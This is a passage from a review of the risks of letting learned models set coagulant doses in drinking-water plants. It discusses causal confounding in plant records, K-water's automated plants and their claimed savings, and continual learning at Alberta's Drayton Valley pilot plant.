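# Risks of using learned predictive models to control water treatment plants

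## How a plant doses water, and why predicting is different from controlling

A water treatment plant takes water from a river, lake or well and makes it safe to drink. Plants that draw on surface water rely mostly on chemicals. Operators add one that makes fine dirt clump together, remove the clumps, and disinfect the remaining water. The right dose depends on the quality of the incoming water, which changes with the weather, the season and what washes off the land upstream. For about thirty years, engineers have trained models on plant records to forecast water quality or suggest a dose. The review *Applications of artificial intelligence (AI) in drinking water treatment processes* counted at least 91 papers since 1997, 41 of them on the clumping step.

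Some utilities have gone beyond displaying a model's forecasts and connected the model to the pumps, so its output directly affects the water. Whether a model that predicts well will also dose well depends on what the plant's records contain, which in turn depends on how people dose water today.

### From the river to the tap

The fine particles that cloud river water carry electric charges that keep them apart. In coagulation, the first step, operators mix in a coagulant, usually an aluminium or iron salt, which neutralises those charges within a fraction of a second. In flocculation, they stir the water slowly, commonly for 10 to 30 minutes, so that the particles collide and grow into visible clumps, or flocs. In a conventional plant, most of the floc then settles out in a tank called a clarifier, and beds of sand catch much of the rest. Turbidity, or cloudiness, is usually measured in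 NTU. According to *Treatment processes, coagulation*, a chapter of guidelines from New Zealand's water regulator, Taumata Arowai, a well-run clarifier should deliver water at 2 NTU or less, and one American goal for filtered water is below 0.10 NTU. Some plants use a membrane instead of sand and clean it periodically by reversing the flow. Disinfection comes last, usually with chlorine.

The coagulant dose matters for health mainly because it affects how well the filters work. *The application of artificial neural networks for the optimization of coagulant dosage* (Griffiths and Andrews, 2011) describes filtration as the final physical barrier to disease-causing microbes, and good coagulation as essential to it. With too little coagulant, particles stay small and pass through the filters, along with microbes. Chlorine kills most bacteria and viruses but does little to *Cryptosporidium*,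 a parasite with a tough shell, so a conventional plant depends on coagulation and filtration to remove it.

Underdosing also leaves more dissolved organic matter in the water, which operators track as total organic carbon (TOC). Puer Liu (2022), in *Improving Water Treatment Using Reinforcement Learning*, notes that some of this carbon reacts with chlorine, which weakens disinfection. The reaction also forms by-products, some of which regulators limit on health grounds.

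Too much coagulant sends dissolved aluminium into the supply. New Zealand's guideline value of 0.1 mg/L is set for aesthetic reasons, although aluminium is a proven concern for kidney dialysis patients. The Irish Environmental Protection Agency's advice note *Optimisation of Chemical Coagulant Dosing at Water Treatment Works* (2014) treats high aluminium chiefly as a sign of poor control over coagulation, which may be letting more harmful contaminants through. Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023), who studied a membrane plant in Canada, report that overdosing can also degrade the membrane filter over the long run.

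Extra coagulant can make the water dirtier. Coagulants are acidic, and each 1 mg/L of alum (aluminium sulphate) uses up about 0.5 mg/L of alkalinity, the water's capacity to absorb acid. Many New Zealand surface waters have less than 20 mg/L of alkalinity, but an alum dose of 50 mg/L, the top of the usual range, would use up about 25 mg/L. Once the alkalinity is gone, no more floc forms, and turbid water and dissolved aluminium can both reach the mains unless operators add lime or soda ash. Taumata Arowai says the shortage commonly arises after heavy rain, when a rule that adds more alum to dirtier water would set a large dose.

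### How operators fix the dose today

The standard way to find a dose is a jar test. An operator fills a row of jars with the same raw water, gives each a different dose, stirs them alike and lets them settle. The best jar is usually the one whose floc forms first, grows largest and leaves the clearest water. A second row at different pH values shows which pH suits the coagulant. Taumata Arowai advises a fresh test whenever the raw water changes. The method carries over to full scale reasonably well. *Jar Testing Made Easy* (Schott, 2020) reports more than 1,400 jar tests for 37 Californian surface-water plants, with field results that validated the procedure. However, the Irish EPA warns that plants which float their floc off on air bubbles may run well at a different dose from the one the jars indicate.

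Nobody runs a jar test every few minutes, so operators keep a chart or table of doses for different kinds of water. The EPA points out that such a chart is already a manual form of feedforward control, in which readings of the incoming water determine the dose. Automating it means replacing the chart with an equation. The agency's worked example fits one to seven simulated jar tests in a spreadsheet:

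dose (mg/L of aluminium) = 0.50 + 0.050 × colour + 0.01 × turbidity

Water with a colour of 15 units and a turbidity of 5 would get a dose of 1.3 mg/L. According to the advice note, the data should cover the full range of conditions, with up to a year's worth at some sites, because the equation can be no better than the tests it is based on.

A dose is a concentration, so the chemical pump has to speed up when the flow through the plant increases. Maintaining 30 mg/L of alum takes 30 kg an hour at a flow of 1,000 cubic metres an hour, and twice that at double the flow. Flow-paced dosing automates only this adjustment, so if the river turns brown while the flow stays constant, the dose doesn't change.

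Feedback control adjusts the dose using measurements of the treated water. The most common version uses a streaming current detector, which samples the water two to five minutes after dosing and measures a signal related to the charge left on the particles. Operators find a good dose by jar test and set the signal it produces as the target. The controller then raises or lowers the dose to hold the signal at that target. The EPA advises setting upper and lower limits on the controller's output and a default dose in case the sample flow fails. It also acknowledges that several factors affect the signal at once, so a single target may not suit a river whose water varies a lot. AguaClara's *Coagulant Automation* argues that the method does not work well at all, because particles can stick together without a neutral surface charge.

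The turbidity of the settled or filtered water is closer to what people care about, but it can only be measured long after the dose that affected it. Automatic corrections based on it tend to "hunt", moving the dose up and down around the right value. The EPA found that people mostly make this correction by hand.

Whatever method is used to choose the dose, other equipment delivers it. At the pilot plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta, where Liu worked, operators enter a setpoint, the target for a quantity such as the dosing rate or mixer speed. A standard feedback rule known as PID control then adjusts the pump or motor until the measured quantity matches the target. The programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer wired to the pumps and valves, runs this feedback control and enforces fixed limits. A learned model normally supplies the setpoint, and the PLC will then deliver a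 wrong dose as accurately as a right one. The EPA recommends an alarm for when the measured coagulant flow differs markedly from the calculated dose, for example by 20%. Because this alarm compares the flow with the calculated dose, it can detect a blocked pump but not an error in the calculation.

Wastewater plants have a similar arrangement. Blowers feed air to tanks of bacteria to hold dissolved oxygen at a setpoint, and pumps add metal salts to remove phosphorus and solids. Methods developed for one kind of plant can also be adapted to the other. For example, Wei Liu (2016) extended a wastewater dosing controller to drinking water and reported that it used up to 10% less coagulant than flow-proportional dosing.

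### Dose models and outcome models

The learned models in this field come in two main kinds, and the papers do not always keep them apart.

A dose model takes readings of the raw water and outputs a dose. It is usually trained to predict the dose the operators chose. An early example comes from Sainte-Foy, Québec, where the plant had stored its readings and its coagulant dose every five minutes for several years. Gagnon and colleagues (1997), in *Modeling of Coagulant Dosage in a Water-Treatment Plant*, trained neural networks on those records to predict the dose, with separate versions for the whole year and for single seasons. Lepage (2012), in *Développement d'outils d'aide à l'opération du système de coagulation-floculation-décantation*, built another model for the same plant from 378,535 records, chosen to represent good past operation as judged by turbidity. Its doses differed from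 the operators' by 5.9% on average.

That figure measures agreement with operators, not whether a different dose would have given better water. The same caution applies to *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Coagulant Dosing in Drinking Water Treatment Plants* (2025), which fitted a regression to 8,303 hourly records from a large Korean plant and explained about 95% of the variation in dose. One of the regression's six inputs was the previous day's average dose. Operators rarely change their dosing overnight without a reason, so some of that accuracy probably comes only from today's dose resembling yesterday's.

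An outcome model takes the dose as one of its inputs and predicts the resulting water quality. To get a recommendation, an engineer holds the raw-water readings fixed, runs the model over a range of doses, and picks the dose with the best prediction. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Settled Water Turbidity for Optimizing Alum Dosage* (2026) proposes using this method to find the alum dose with the lowest predicted turbidity. Its model, trained on 7,975 hourly records from the Ambathale plant in Sri Lanka, explained 79% of the variation in settled turbidity, with an average error of about 0.3 NTU.

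*Machine Learning in Water Coagulation Optimization*, by Diakubama, describes a commercial version from the engineering firm Jacobs. A dashboard for a plant in Davis, California, shows operators the current dose beside a recommended one (22.0 and 21.5 mg/L in the example) and the projected saving. Over five months, the recommended doses would have cut coagulant costs by a projected average of 9%. This assumes that the water would have stayed as clean at the lower doses as the model predicted.

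Lepage also built outcome models for Sainte-Foy to predict the organic carbon left after settling, but judged them too preliminary to install. They were based on one year of twice-daily measurements and needed more data from periods when the water was changing. Only the dose model was ready for use in the short term. A dose model is easier to build because every plant that logs its pumps has the training data, but it learns the operators' habits.

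Either kind of model can run open-loop or closed-loop. In open-loop use, a person receives the output and decides whether to act on it. In closed-loop control, plant measurements determine the next action without a person deciding. Control engineers often reserve "closed loop" for feedback from the result, but for the risks of learned models, whether a person decides matters more. The EPA's procedure for an ordinary dosing equation moves from open-loop to closed-loop use. Staff first apply the calculated doses by hand until they trust them, then switch to automatic control under supervision, and afterwards review its performance periodically. Learned models have also moved to automatic control. Water Research Foundation's *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Control and Optimization of a Full-Scale WTP* (2006) describes a project with the Canadian utility EPCOR that put neural networks in automatic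 control of a full-scale clarifier.

### Seeing a dose and imposing a dose

Let X stand for the readings a model receives, A for the dose, and Y for the quality of the water afterwards, say its settled turbidity. An outcome model trained on plant records estimates

E[Y | X, A=a]

which is the average turbidity in those hours when the readings were X and operators chose dose a. A controller needs

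E[Y | X, do(A=a)]

which is the average turbidity that would follow if something imposed dose a in every hour with readings X, whatever the operators would have chosen. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal inference. It marks the difference between finding a dose in the records and setting one.

To see when the two quantities differ, suppose that some condition U affects the water but is missing from the model's inputs: the type of organic matter in the river, for instance. Suppose too that X and U between them cover everything that influences both the dose and the result. Then

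E[Y | X, A=a] = Σ E[Y | X, a, U] × P(U | X, a)

E[Y | X, do(A=a)] = Σ E[Y | X, a, U] × P(U | X)

with each sum running over the possible values of U. The first factor, which holds the chemistry, is the same in both lines. Only the weights differ. The records weight each kind of water by how often it occurred when operators chose dose a; the controller needs it weighted by how often it occurs at all. If the choice of dose had nothing to do with U once X is known, the weights match and the forecast is also a correct guide to action. But operators look at the floc, run jar tests and hear about storms upstream, and if they raise the dose when the water looks difficult, high doses in the records will go with difficult water.

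A jar test avoids this problem because all the jars hold the same water, so U is the same in each, and the tester assigns the doses. It is a small experiment on do(A=a), and its main weakness is that a jar doesn't fully reproduce the conditions in a plant.

Low forecast error does not show that a model can predict the effect of changing the dose. Engineers usually test a model on records held back from training, as the Sri Lankan study did with the last fifth of its data. Those records come from the same plant under the same operating habits, so the test measures only how well the model forecasts under those habits. If a high dose is a sign of difficult water, a model that treats it as a sign will score better on this test, but an optimiser that reads the same pattern as an effect of the dose will cut the coagulant when it is most needed.

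The trouble can arise with no hidden condition at all. Imagine a plant whose operators always follow the dosing equation given earlier. In every record, the quantity

a − 0.50 − 0.050 × colour − 0.01 × turbidity

equals zero. Take any outcome model that fits those records and add this quantity to it, multiplied by any number at all. Not one forecast on the records changes, and neither does the error on any held-back data from the same plant. Yet the predicted effect of raising the dose has changed by exactly the number chosen. Two models with identical scores could recommend opposite changes, and the records could not settle which was right. Real operators are less consistent than this, which helps, though how much it helps varies from plant to plant. Janjua and colleagues mention that the designers of a learning controller for heating and cooling in buildings avoided training it on operator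 data for a related reason: the operators had tried too few of the possible actions.

None of this is an objection to forecasting itself. Zhang (2002), in *Artificial Neural Network*, describes a model that predicted the colour of the raw water reaching Edmonton's Rossdale plant during the spring runoff of 1999. The plant's dosing cannot change the river, so forecast error was the right test of that model. A wrong estimate also doesn't do much damage if an experienced operator checks it before changing the dose, because the operator can notice some of what the model misses. Closing the loop removes the operator's knowledge from the decision and lets the model's errors affect the water.

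People who accept this still disagree about what a utility should do. Some think it can hand control to a model trained on its records, provided the records are rich enough and the PLC's limits hold. Others think no fixed set of records will ever be enough. Janjua and colleagues argue that a plant's sensors will probably never capture the full state of the river and the equipment, so a model must keep learning on the live plant. Their results concern prediction, which they treat as a step towards control. The most cautious would use the model only for advice and have a person decide each dose.

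## The case for giving control to models trained on plant records

The most optimistic view is that a model trained on past records can take control. The argument for it starts with the shortcomings of dosing by hand. Shin (2025), in *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, a presentation for South Korea's state water corporation, said that operators take more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the river. According to *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Coagulant Dosing in Drinking Water Treatment Plants*, staff typically reset the dose by jar test only once a day and rely on flow pacing between tests.

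Operators also differ from one another. Huang, Chen and colleagues, in *A precise dosing system based on a coagulation reaction model*, attribute unstable settled water partly to that variation and add that operators tend to dose too much. Experienced staff are also leaving. Hiroshima Prefecture in Japan began automating its plants because it expected many veteran staff to retire, according to 広島県's *上下水道ＤＸの推進に向けた取組について* (2021). Data is plentiful. K-water handles up to 7.4 billion pieces of data a day across its operations, according to Aquatech's *K-Water teams up with OpenAI for water management*.

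The difference between observing a dose in the records and setting one is less of a problem for this argument than it might seem. A model that reproduces the doses competent operators chose for similar water stays among doses with a track record, so it doesn't need to predict what an untried dose would do. Feedback from the settled water can correct its smaller errors, and the PLC caps the larger ones. The utility gets its operators' usual practice, applied every few minutes at any hour. The main condition is that the model's inputs include whatever the operators were responding to.

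### How K-water's system sets a dose

K-water built its system at Hwaseong, a plant south of Seoul that can treat 260,000 cubic metres of water a day. It tried using learned models to set coagulant doses there in 2019 and 2020, then ran a pilot covering the whole plant from January 2021 to April 2022. Shin's presentation and an undated set of lecture slides, *AI and Digital Twin Water Treatment Plant*, describe how the dosing works.

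Engineers begin with one to three years of operating and laboratory records, and filter the sensor readings to remove spikes and smooth the rest. At Hwaseong they compared several combinations of 26 candidate inputs, including algae counts, total organic carbon and alkalinity measured elsewhere in the supply system. For the live trial they kept four: turbidity, pH, electrical conductivity and temperature. They chose these partly because they wanted a value every minute, and counts of *Synedra*, an alga that can clog filters, reached them through a messaging app.

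A clustering algorithm then sorts the past water into ten types with similar readings. Shin gives normal water, high turbidity, heavy rainfall and excessive algae as examples. Engineers fit a separate linear or non-linear regression model to the doses for each type. On held-back records from Hwaseong, these models explained between 90% and 99% of the variation in the dose of one coagulant, depending on the type of water.

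In operation, software classifies the incoming water and runs the model for that type every one to five minutes. It sends the resulting dosing rate to the plant's controls, then adjusts the dose using measurements of the treated water. The target for settled turbidity is 0.5 NTU, according to the lecture slides. When a storm muddies the river, the dose can start to rise within about five minutes, well before an operator could finish a laboratory test. K-water has also built models for seven other steps, including inlet valves, mixer speeds, chlorine, ozone and the filter schedule.

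The choice of four inputs is the weakest part of this design. It leaves out algae, total organic carbon (TOC) and alkalinity, which can run out after heavy rain. The four sensors provide some of the missing information indirectly, since conductivity tends to follow dissolved minerals and an algal bloom raises the pH by day. These indirect measurements may be good enough in most weeks, but the software has to detect "excessive algae" without an algae count, while an operator can read the message about *Synedra*.

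It is also unclear how far the system has replaced human decisions. A1-HRD (2025), a network of Asian water utilities whose members visited Hwaseong in October 2024, reported that "Human involvement is minimal" in setting chemical doses. The plant still had 25 employees. The lecture slides describe selective use of the AI, with operators stepping in when necessary. K-water's list of its research projects, *K water 핵심기술 참고자료* (2025), still classes fully autonomous treatment as in development or planned. Plants with the system installed therefore do not all run without human decisions.

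### The spread to 43 plants and the savings claimed

Between 2022 and 2024 K-water extended the system to 43 plants, spending $31.9 million on top of $2.73 million for the pilot. By June 2026 the number of plants had reached 44, according to 이 (2026), in *마키나락스, 수돗물 생산 현장에 생성형 AI 심는다*, a news report on plans to add generative AI to the system. K-water has also begun to export the technology, with a contract for a plant in Hanoi, the second in Vietnam, reported by 주 (2026) in *수자원공사, 베트남에 제2호 AI 정수장 기술 수출…하노이 송둥정수장 도입*. Busan Metropolitan City plans to finish its own AI infrastructure in 2029.

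Shin gave the savings as $6.65 million, $6.76 million and $6.79 million a year on different slides. Most of the claimed benefit does not depend on whether a model can choose a dose. Chemicals and disinfection account for only $1.94 million, or about $45,000 per plant. Cheaper inspection of equipment accounts for $3.15 million, and most of the remainder is electricity.

The Blue Dot Network, which certifies infrastructure projects, certified Hwaseong in November 2025. Its *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant* puts the savings across 43 plants at about 9.5 billion won a year, or $6.8 million at Shin's exchange rate. That matches K-water's total, but the Blue Dot Network calls it a projection, whereas Shin listed it among the results. The percentages agree less well. The table below compares them with those in the World Economic Forum's 2023 award citation for Hwaseong, which Aquatech quotes.

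| Source | Chemical use | Electricity | Labour efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin, first dosing trial, 2019–20 | −4% | not given | not given |
| World Economic Forum, quoted by Aquatech | −19% | −10% | +42% |
| Blue Dot Network | −14% | −10% | +78% |

Some of this spread may arise because the figures cover different things. The 4% comes from a trial of coagulant dosing alone, while the larger figures came after K-water had automated the whole plant. The Forum's wording could also refer to K-water as a whole. But neither the citation nor the certifier's case study gives a baseline year, so outsiders cannot reconcile the numbers. The lecture slides also repeat the 4% for the plant in full automatic operation, and value it at about 10 million won a year, or roughly $7,000. That is less than a sixth of the average chemical saving per plant implied by Shin's total. Larger plants and savings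 on disinfectant might explain the gap.

### Other plants under automatic dosing

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) achieved the largest saving in coagulant with a different design, described in *Hybrid data and knowledge driven approach for determining coagulant dosing*. They trained a gated recurrent unit, a neural network suited to sequences of readings, to predict both the dose a plant needs and the turbidity that will follow. Their controller combines feedforward dosing with feedback, which matters because the measured turbidity arrives so late. They also added an expert system, a set of rules based on human knowledge of dosing, so that the controller doesn't depend on learned patterns alone.

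On test data, the predictions were off by an average of 1.61% for the dose and 0.86% for turbidity. The researchers then installed the system in a working plant and compared 2023 with 2021. Average coagulant use fell by 7.83 mg/L, or 27.96%, which implies a drop from about 28 mg/L to about 20 mg/L. The coefficient of variation of the treated water's turbidity fell by 5.58% compared with the monthly average for 2021.

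The coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, measures how steady the turbidity was. A plant can lower it without making the water any clearer. If average turbidity rose from 0.50 to 0.53 NTU while the standard deviation stayed the same, the coefficient would fall by almost 6%. A lower coefficient is compatible with better water, but anyone judging a 28% cut in coagulant would also want to see the average turbidity and the turbidity in the worst hours.

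In May 2025, the waterworks in Daejeon, South Korea, began automatic coagulant dosing at its Wolpyeong plant, using turbidity, pH, temperature and other readings. The city expected a saving of about 5%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. That figure dates from the system's launch, so it isn't evidence of how the system performed.

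The Korea Institute of Civil Engineering and Building Technology announced its own demonstration that December. Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* describes seven models that predict the coagulant dose every hour and software that tests each dose on a virtual copy of the plant before applying it to the real one. During 12 weeks of official verification, chemical use averaged 6.88% lower than with previous methods, and turbidity stayed at 1 NTU or less.

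The announcement doesn't specify whether that limit applied to clarified or filtered water. It would be respectable for water leaving a clarifier, but for filtered water it would be ten times the American goal of 0.10 NTU. The virtual plant is a sensible precaution against wild outputs, but any further benefit depends on how KICT built it. A simulation fitted to the same records as the dose models could have the same errors and let a bad dose through.

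### What a before-and-after comparison measures

Of the savings above, the one with the clearest published comparison is Wang and colleagues' 28%, and it shows the problem with all such figures. Write D(controller, year) for the average dose that a given way of running the plant would produce with a given year's water. Then

D(new, 2023) − D(old, 2021) = [D(new, 2023) − D(old, 2023)] + [D(old, 2023) − D(old, 2021)]

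The first bracket is the effect of the new controller. The second is the change in dose that would have happened anyway under the old way of working, because the river was different. Both contain D(old, 2023), the dose the operators would have used in 2023, which nobody observed.

River water can change a great deal from year to year. In *정수처리공정에서의 빅데이터와 활용방안*, the K-water researcher 형 (2024) counted 124 days in 2014 when one Korean plant's raw water exceeded 6.60 NTU, and 21 in 2015. Any controller installed there at the start of 2015 would probably have looked very successful, because turbid days were much less frequent that year. A model trained only on the 2015 records would have had very little turbid water to learn from.

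The Irish EPA's dosing equation gives a dose of 1.80 mg/L of aluminium for water with a turbidity of 5 NTU and a colour of 25 units. If the colour falls to 15 units, the dose falls to 1.30 mg/L, which is 28% less with the same controller. Clearer water may not explain Wang and colleagues' result, but a drop of that size can't be credited to the controller until someone has ruled out a change in the water. A comparison across two years also includes the effects of any change in coagulant, sensor or turbidity target.

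Short trials have the same problem with seasons. KICT's *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Coagulant Dosing* used 2020 records from a Korean plant where the average dose in August was about three times February's. With a swing that large, the result of a 12-week trial depends heavily on the baseline. KICT's 6.88% could be entirely real, but a slightly mismatched baseline could also have produced it. Switching between the old and new controllers on the same river would provide the missing comparison.

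### Copying operators and saving chemicals

형 also tested how much chemical a dose model would have saved. A random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, learned to predict one plant's dose of polyaluminium chloride. From August to November, with a gap of about twelve days, the operators used 386,300 kg. The model would have used 383,919 kg, or 0.6% less.

That is expected from a model fitted to operators' doses. Huang and colleagues make a related criticism, that most machine-learning systems in this field learn from the human judgments they are supposed to improve on. So if a plant reports a saving of 14% or 28%, something other than imitation produced it. The feedback may have reduced the dose, engineers may have trained the model on periods when operators used lower doses, or the raw water may have been easier to treat.

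The optimistic view's best safety argument is that the model stays close to what operators did, but its best economic argument is that the model uses less coagulant than they did. The larger the reduction, the weaker the safety argument. A cut of 4% weakens it very little, since it is probably well within the variation between one shift and the next. A cut of 28% takes the plant into doses that operators may seldom have tried in similar water, so their track record offers much less reassurance. That dose may still be right, but the evidence has to come from testing the water rather than from operators' past choices.

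In Hiroshima Prefecture's trial at the Shirogase plant, which began in October 2020, operators worked out a dose about every 30 minutes while the AI calculated its own from the same conditions. The prefecture reported that the two sets of doses roughly matched. This test of agreement is a good check for gross errors, and it puts nobody at risk. But a model that copies operators' habit of overdosing would pass it, and so would one that agrees with operators on ordinary days but fails in a flood, if no such flood occurred during the trial.

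### Outside scrutiny and the argument from experience

Most of these results come from the organisations that built or run the systems. The closest to an outside measurement is KICT's 12-week verification, for which the Korea Water Technology Certification Institute issued a performance certificate. The Blue Dot Network says its certification independently validates Hwaseong's technological performance, but its case study describes no test. K-water is leading work on an international standard for such plants, ISO 25288. None of these accounts reports any faults or the override rate, which is how often operators rejected or replaced the system's dose. Across 43 plants over several years, sensors must have failed and operators must have intervened, so these omissions are more likely due to selective publication than to a perfect record.

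In a related programme, South Korea's government spent more than 60 billion won on "smart" wastewater plants meant to save electricity and chemicals. 김 (2026), in *[단독] 600억 스마트 하수처리장, 성능기준 없었다…5곳은 전기·약품 더 써*, reported from ministry figures that the programme had no performance standard, and that 5 of its 17 sites used more power or chemicals during the project. These were sewage works, so the results don't count directly against K-water's system. Sewage that is harder to treat can also make a plant look less efficient than it is, just as water that is easier to treat can make one look more efficient. Still, the public learned of the increases only after a lawmaker obtained the data.

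Supporters can reply that critics are demanding the wrong kind of proof. Hwaseong has used learned dosing since 2022, through several rainy seasons, and dozens of other plants have adopted it. Supporters would argue that if it were dangerous, someone would have noticed by now. Utilities judge pumps and operators by their service records, and few utilities have ever run a randomised trial of their dosing charts.

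This argument is reasonable, and it does rule out the worst fears, because a system that regularly misjudged ordinary water could hardly have stayed in service at so many plants. The argument is weaker for rare events. Suppose, for illustration, that 43 plants each have five severe storms a year and that a year passes without a dosing failure. When n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, which here is 3/215, or 1.4% per storm. A year without failures would therefore still be compatible with an average of about three failures a year across all the plants. Five such years would lower that limit to less than one failure a year.

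The calculation also assumes that the model was in control during the storms. If operators took over whenever the river looked bad, the clean record is partly their work and doesn't show how the model would have performed without them. K-water presumably has the logs to settle this. Publishing the hours each plant spent under automatic dosing in high-turbidity water, along with every override and its reason, would strengthen the optimists' case more than reporting another percentage saved.

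## The case for models that keep learning on the live plant

A model that copies good operators can still go out of date. The river changes with the seasons, membranes wear and sensors get dirty, but a model fitted to last year's records stays the same until someone retrains it. Martha White, Adam White and their colleagues at the University of Alberta therefore argue that a model should keep learning during use. They work on reinforcement learning, in which software learns what to do by trying actions and observing a numerical reward. The University of Alberta's *AI pilot project aims to make water treatment greener* (2020) describes the small plant inside the Drayton Valley waterworks where the project began.

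### What the sensors miss

Janjua and colleagues set out the argument in 2023, listing influences on a plant that no utility could reasonably measure. Snow builds up across the watershed and affects how far the river rises in spring. The riverbed erodes, farmers change what they put on their fields, and a fire in town suddenly draws extra water. Even a complete history of the plant's readings would leave gaps, because nobody knows the conditions before the readings began.

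A treatment plant is partially observable, meaning that its sensor readings don't include everything that determines what happens next. Suppose that water with a given set of readings settles to 0.4 NTU when it carries one kind of organic matter and to 1.0 NTU when it carries another. If the two kinds were equally common in the training records, the model will forecast 0.7. During a spring melt that brings almost entirely the second kind, the right forecast is close to 1.0. A model that keeps learning will drift towards 1.0, even though no sensor identifies the organic matter.

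Continued learning helps only if the hidden condition lasts longer than the model takes to adjust. If the river switched back to the easier kind overnight, the adapted model would be wrong by 0.6 NTU and the frozen one by only 0.3. The argument therefore applies better to seasonal changes and worn membranes than to sudden storms.

Conditions at the Drayton Valley pilot plant change both slowly and quickly. Its sensors produce 480 values every second, or about 15 billion a year. In winter the river runs clear and cold under ice. The spring melt brings more water, turbidity and organic matter, and heavy rain and mountain snowmelt can cause further surges in early summer.

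Other changes in the data come from the plant itself. Dirt and moisture make the sensors noisy until an operator cleans them. The plant also switches regularly from production mode to backwash mode, which reverses the flow to clean the membrane. Backwashing lasts a couple of minutes and changes the normal range of many readings. A model can learn the backwash schedule, but it can't predict an operator's decision to shut the plant down.

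Janjua and colleagues supplied some of the missing context by adding a running average of each sensor's readings, weighted toward recent ones, to their neural network's inputs. They used the 185 sensors that remained after they discarded those whose readings never changed. Another 14 inputs describe the plant's mode.

### Predicting a running total

A conventional forecast estimates what a sensor will read at a set time in the future. The Alberta group instead predicts a weighted total of all the sensor's future readings:

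G_t = o_{t+1} + γ × o_{t+2} + γ² × o_{t+3} + … = Σ γ^j × o_{t+1+j}, for j = 0, 1, 2, …

Here o is the reading, and γ, the discount, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that gives later readings less weight. A general value function (GVF) estimates this total from the plant's current state. It works like an ordinary value function in reinforcement learning, except that it can predict any signal, not just reward. The horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so with one reading a second, γ = 0.99 covers about the next 100 seconds. If membrane pressure, scaled to run from 0 to 1, stayed at 0.6 forever, the total at that discount would be 0.6/0.01 = 60.

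Nobody can wait for an infinite sum to finish. Temporal-difference (TD) learning gets around this by using each prediction to correct the one before it. Suppose the network predicts a total of 55. A second later the pressure reads 0.60, and the network predicts 56 from the new state. The earlier prediction should have been about

0.60 + 0.99 × 56 = 56.04

so it was 1.04 too low. This difference is the TD error. With a learning rate of 0.1, and one stored prediction for each state, the update raises the earlier prediction by 0.104, to 55.104. A neural network has no separate entry for each state, so the update changes its weights, w, instead:

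w ← w + α × [o_{t+1} + γ × f(s_{t+1}) − f(s_t)] × ∇f(s_t)

In this formula, f is the network's prediction, s is the state built from the readings, and α is the learning rate. The bracketed term is the TD error, and the gradient ∇f(s_t) measures how much each weight affected the earlier prediction. Janjua and colleagues note that this method can diverge with neural networks, but the simple version worked on their data.

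An n-step forecast predicts a single reading, o_{t+n}. Engineers find it easier to interpret, but a model can't learn from it until the error can be measured n steps later. For a forecast 100 seconds ahead, the delay is 100 seconds rather than one.

The drawback of a GVF is that its total does not show the timing of changes. With γ = 0.99, a one-second jump of 1.0 in the next reading adds 1.0 to the total, and so does a permanent rise of 0.01. An operator worried about a turbidity spike needs to tell these apart.

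On five sensors, the GVF predictions had lower normalised errors than 100-step forecasts. Janjua and colleagues acknowledge that the errors aren't directly comparable, because a smoothed total may be easier to predict than a single reading. The practical advantage of GVFs is that they can learn at every step.

### Frozen and updating models compared

The researchers tested whether continued learning helps by comparing networks frozen after training with networks that kept updating. Freezing did little harm when the gap between training and prediction was short. A frozen network trained on four days of data from November 2022 predicted the fifth day well, probably because little changed in a day.

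The researchers then tried a longer gap between training and testing. They trained a network on data from 1 to 23 November and tested a frozen copy and an updating copy on data from 1 to 7 December. They used one reading every ten seconds, which extended the prediction horizon to about 17 minutes. Both copies' predictions of water temperature and membrane pressure were far off at first. The updating copy's predictions moved close to the correct values and stayed there for the rest of the week, while the frozen copy could not adjust. The paper plots these results but gives no error values, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

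The frozen copy was also a weak baseline. The researchers used the last week of November to choose the updating copy's learning rate, so the frozen copy had no training data from the week before the test. They had also trained for up to 50,000 passes through the data and selected the network with the lowest error on that same data, which risks overfitting. A network retrained on 30 November and then frozen might have done nearly as well as the updating copy.

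The study tested only prediction, without choosing doses or moving valves. It replayed recorded data in order, which is equivalent to running live for a forecast but not for a controller, because a controller's doses would change the later readings.

Janjua and colleagues call their work a feasibility study and list dosing among the next steps, although Liu's separate work at the pilot plant had already dealt with dosing decisions. They describe standard reinforcement learning methods for direct control as "notoriously brittle and difficult to tune". They prefer to use the predictions in fixed if-then rules, which might, for example, start a backwash when predicted pressure passes a limit. Operators could read the rule, and the updating prediction would adapt it to current conditions.

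### Choosing how fast to learn

The best learning rate for a model that keeps learning depends on how much the plant has changed. Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, tested this with membrane pressure at Drayton Valley. They trained a network on the first six months of a year-long record that began in March 2022, then let it update at different rates on replayed data from April, May and July 2023.

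In April, very low learning rates, which leave the network almost frozen, worked well even though the training data was about six months old. The lowest rates did worse in test periods further from the training data. This is better evidence for continued learning than the 2023 comparison because it shows that the need for updating grows as conditions change. The April result also suggests that a nearly frozen model can sometimes work well for months, at least for predicting one sensor's readings a short time ahead.

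A utility has to choose the learning rate before it knows how much the river will change. The researchers therefore used the records to build a simulated plant, which finds past moments similar to the present one and uses what happened next as its prediction. Learning rates of around 0.00001 to 0.0001 worked best in the simulation, but it didn't reproduce the differences between test months. Starting it from past moments that resembled the target month barely helped, even though finding those moments required readings from that month, which a utility wouldn't have in advance.

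The wrong learning rate can do serious damage. In the thesis *Calibration Models for Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Coblin (2024) left the highest rate, 0.1, off one set of graphs because its errors were so large. Coblin warns that a badly tuned controller could put large amounts of chemicals into the water. A controller could also become unstable if it retrains on the results of its own doses, and tests on replayed data would not reveal this.

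Predicting accurately over longer horizons is another obstacle. Coblin reduced the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.9 because the longer predictions weren't accurate enough. With one reading every ten seconds, the resulting horizon is about 100 seconds. A change in coagulant dose can take up to 30 minutes to affect membrane pressure, so a dosing controller would probably need to predict much further ahead.

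### RLCore and RLTune

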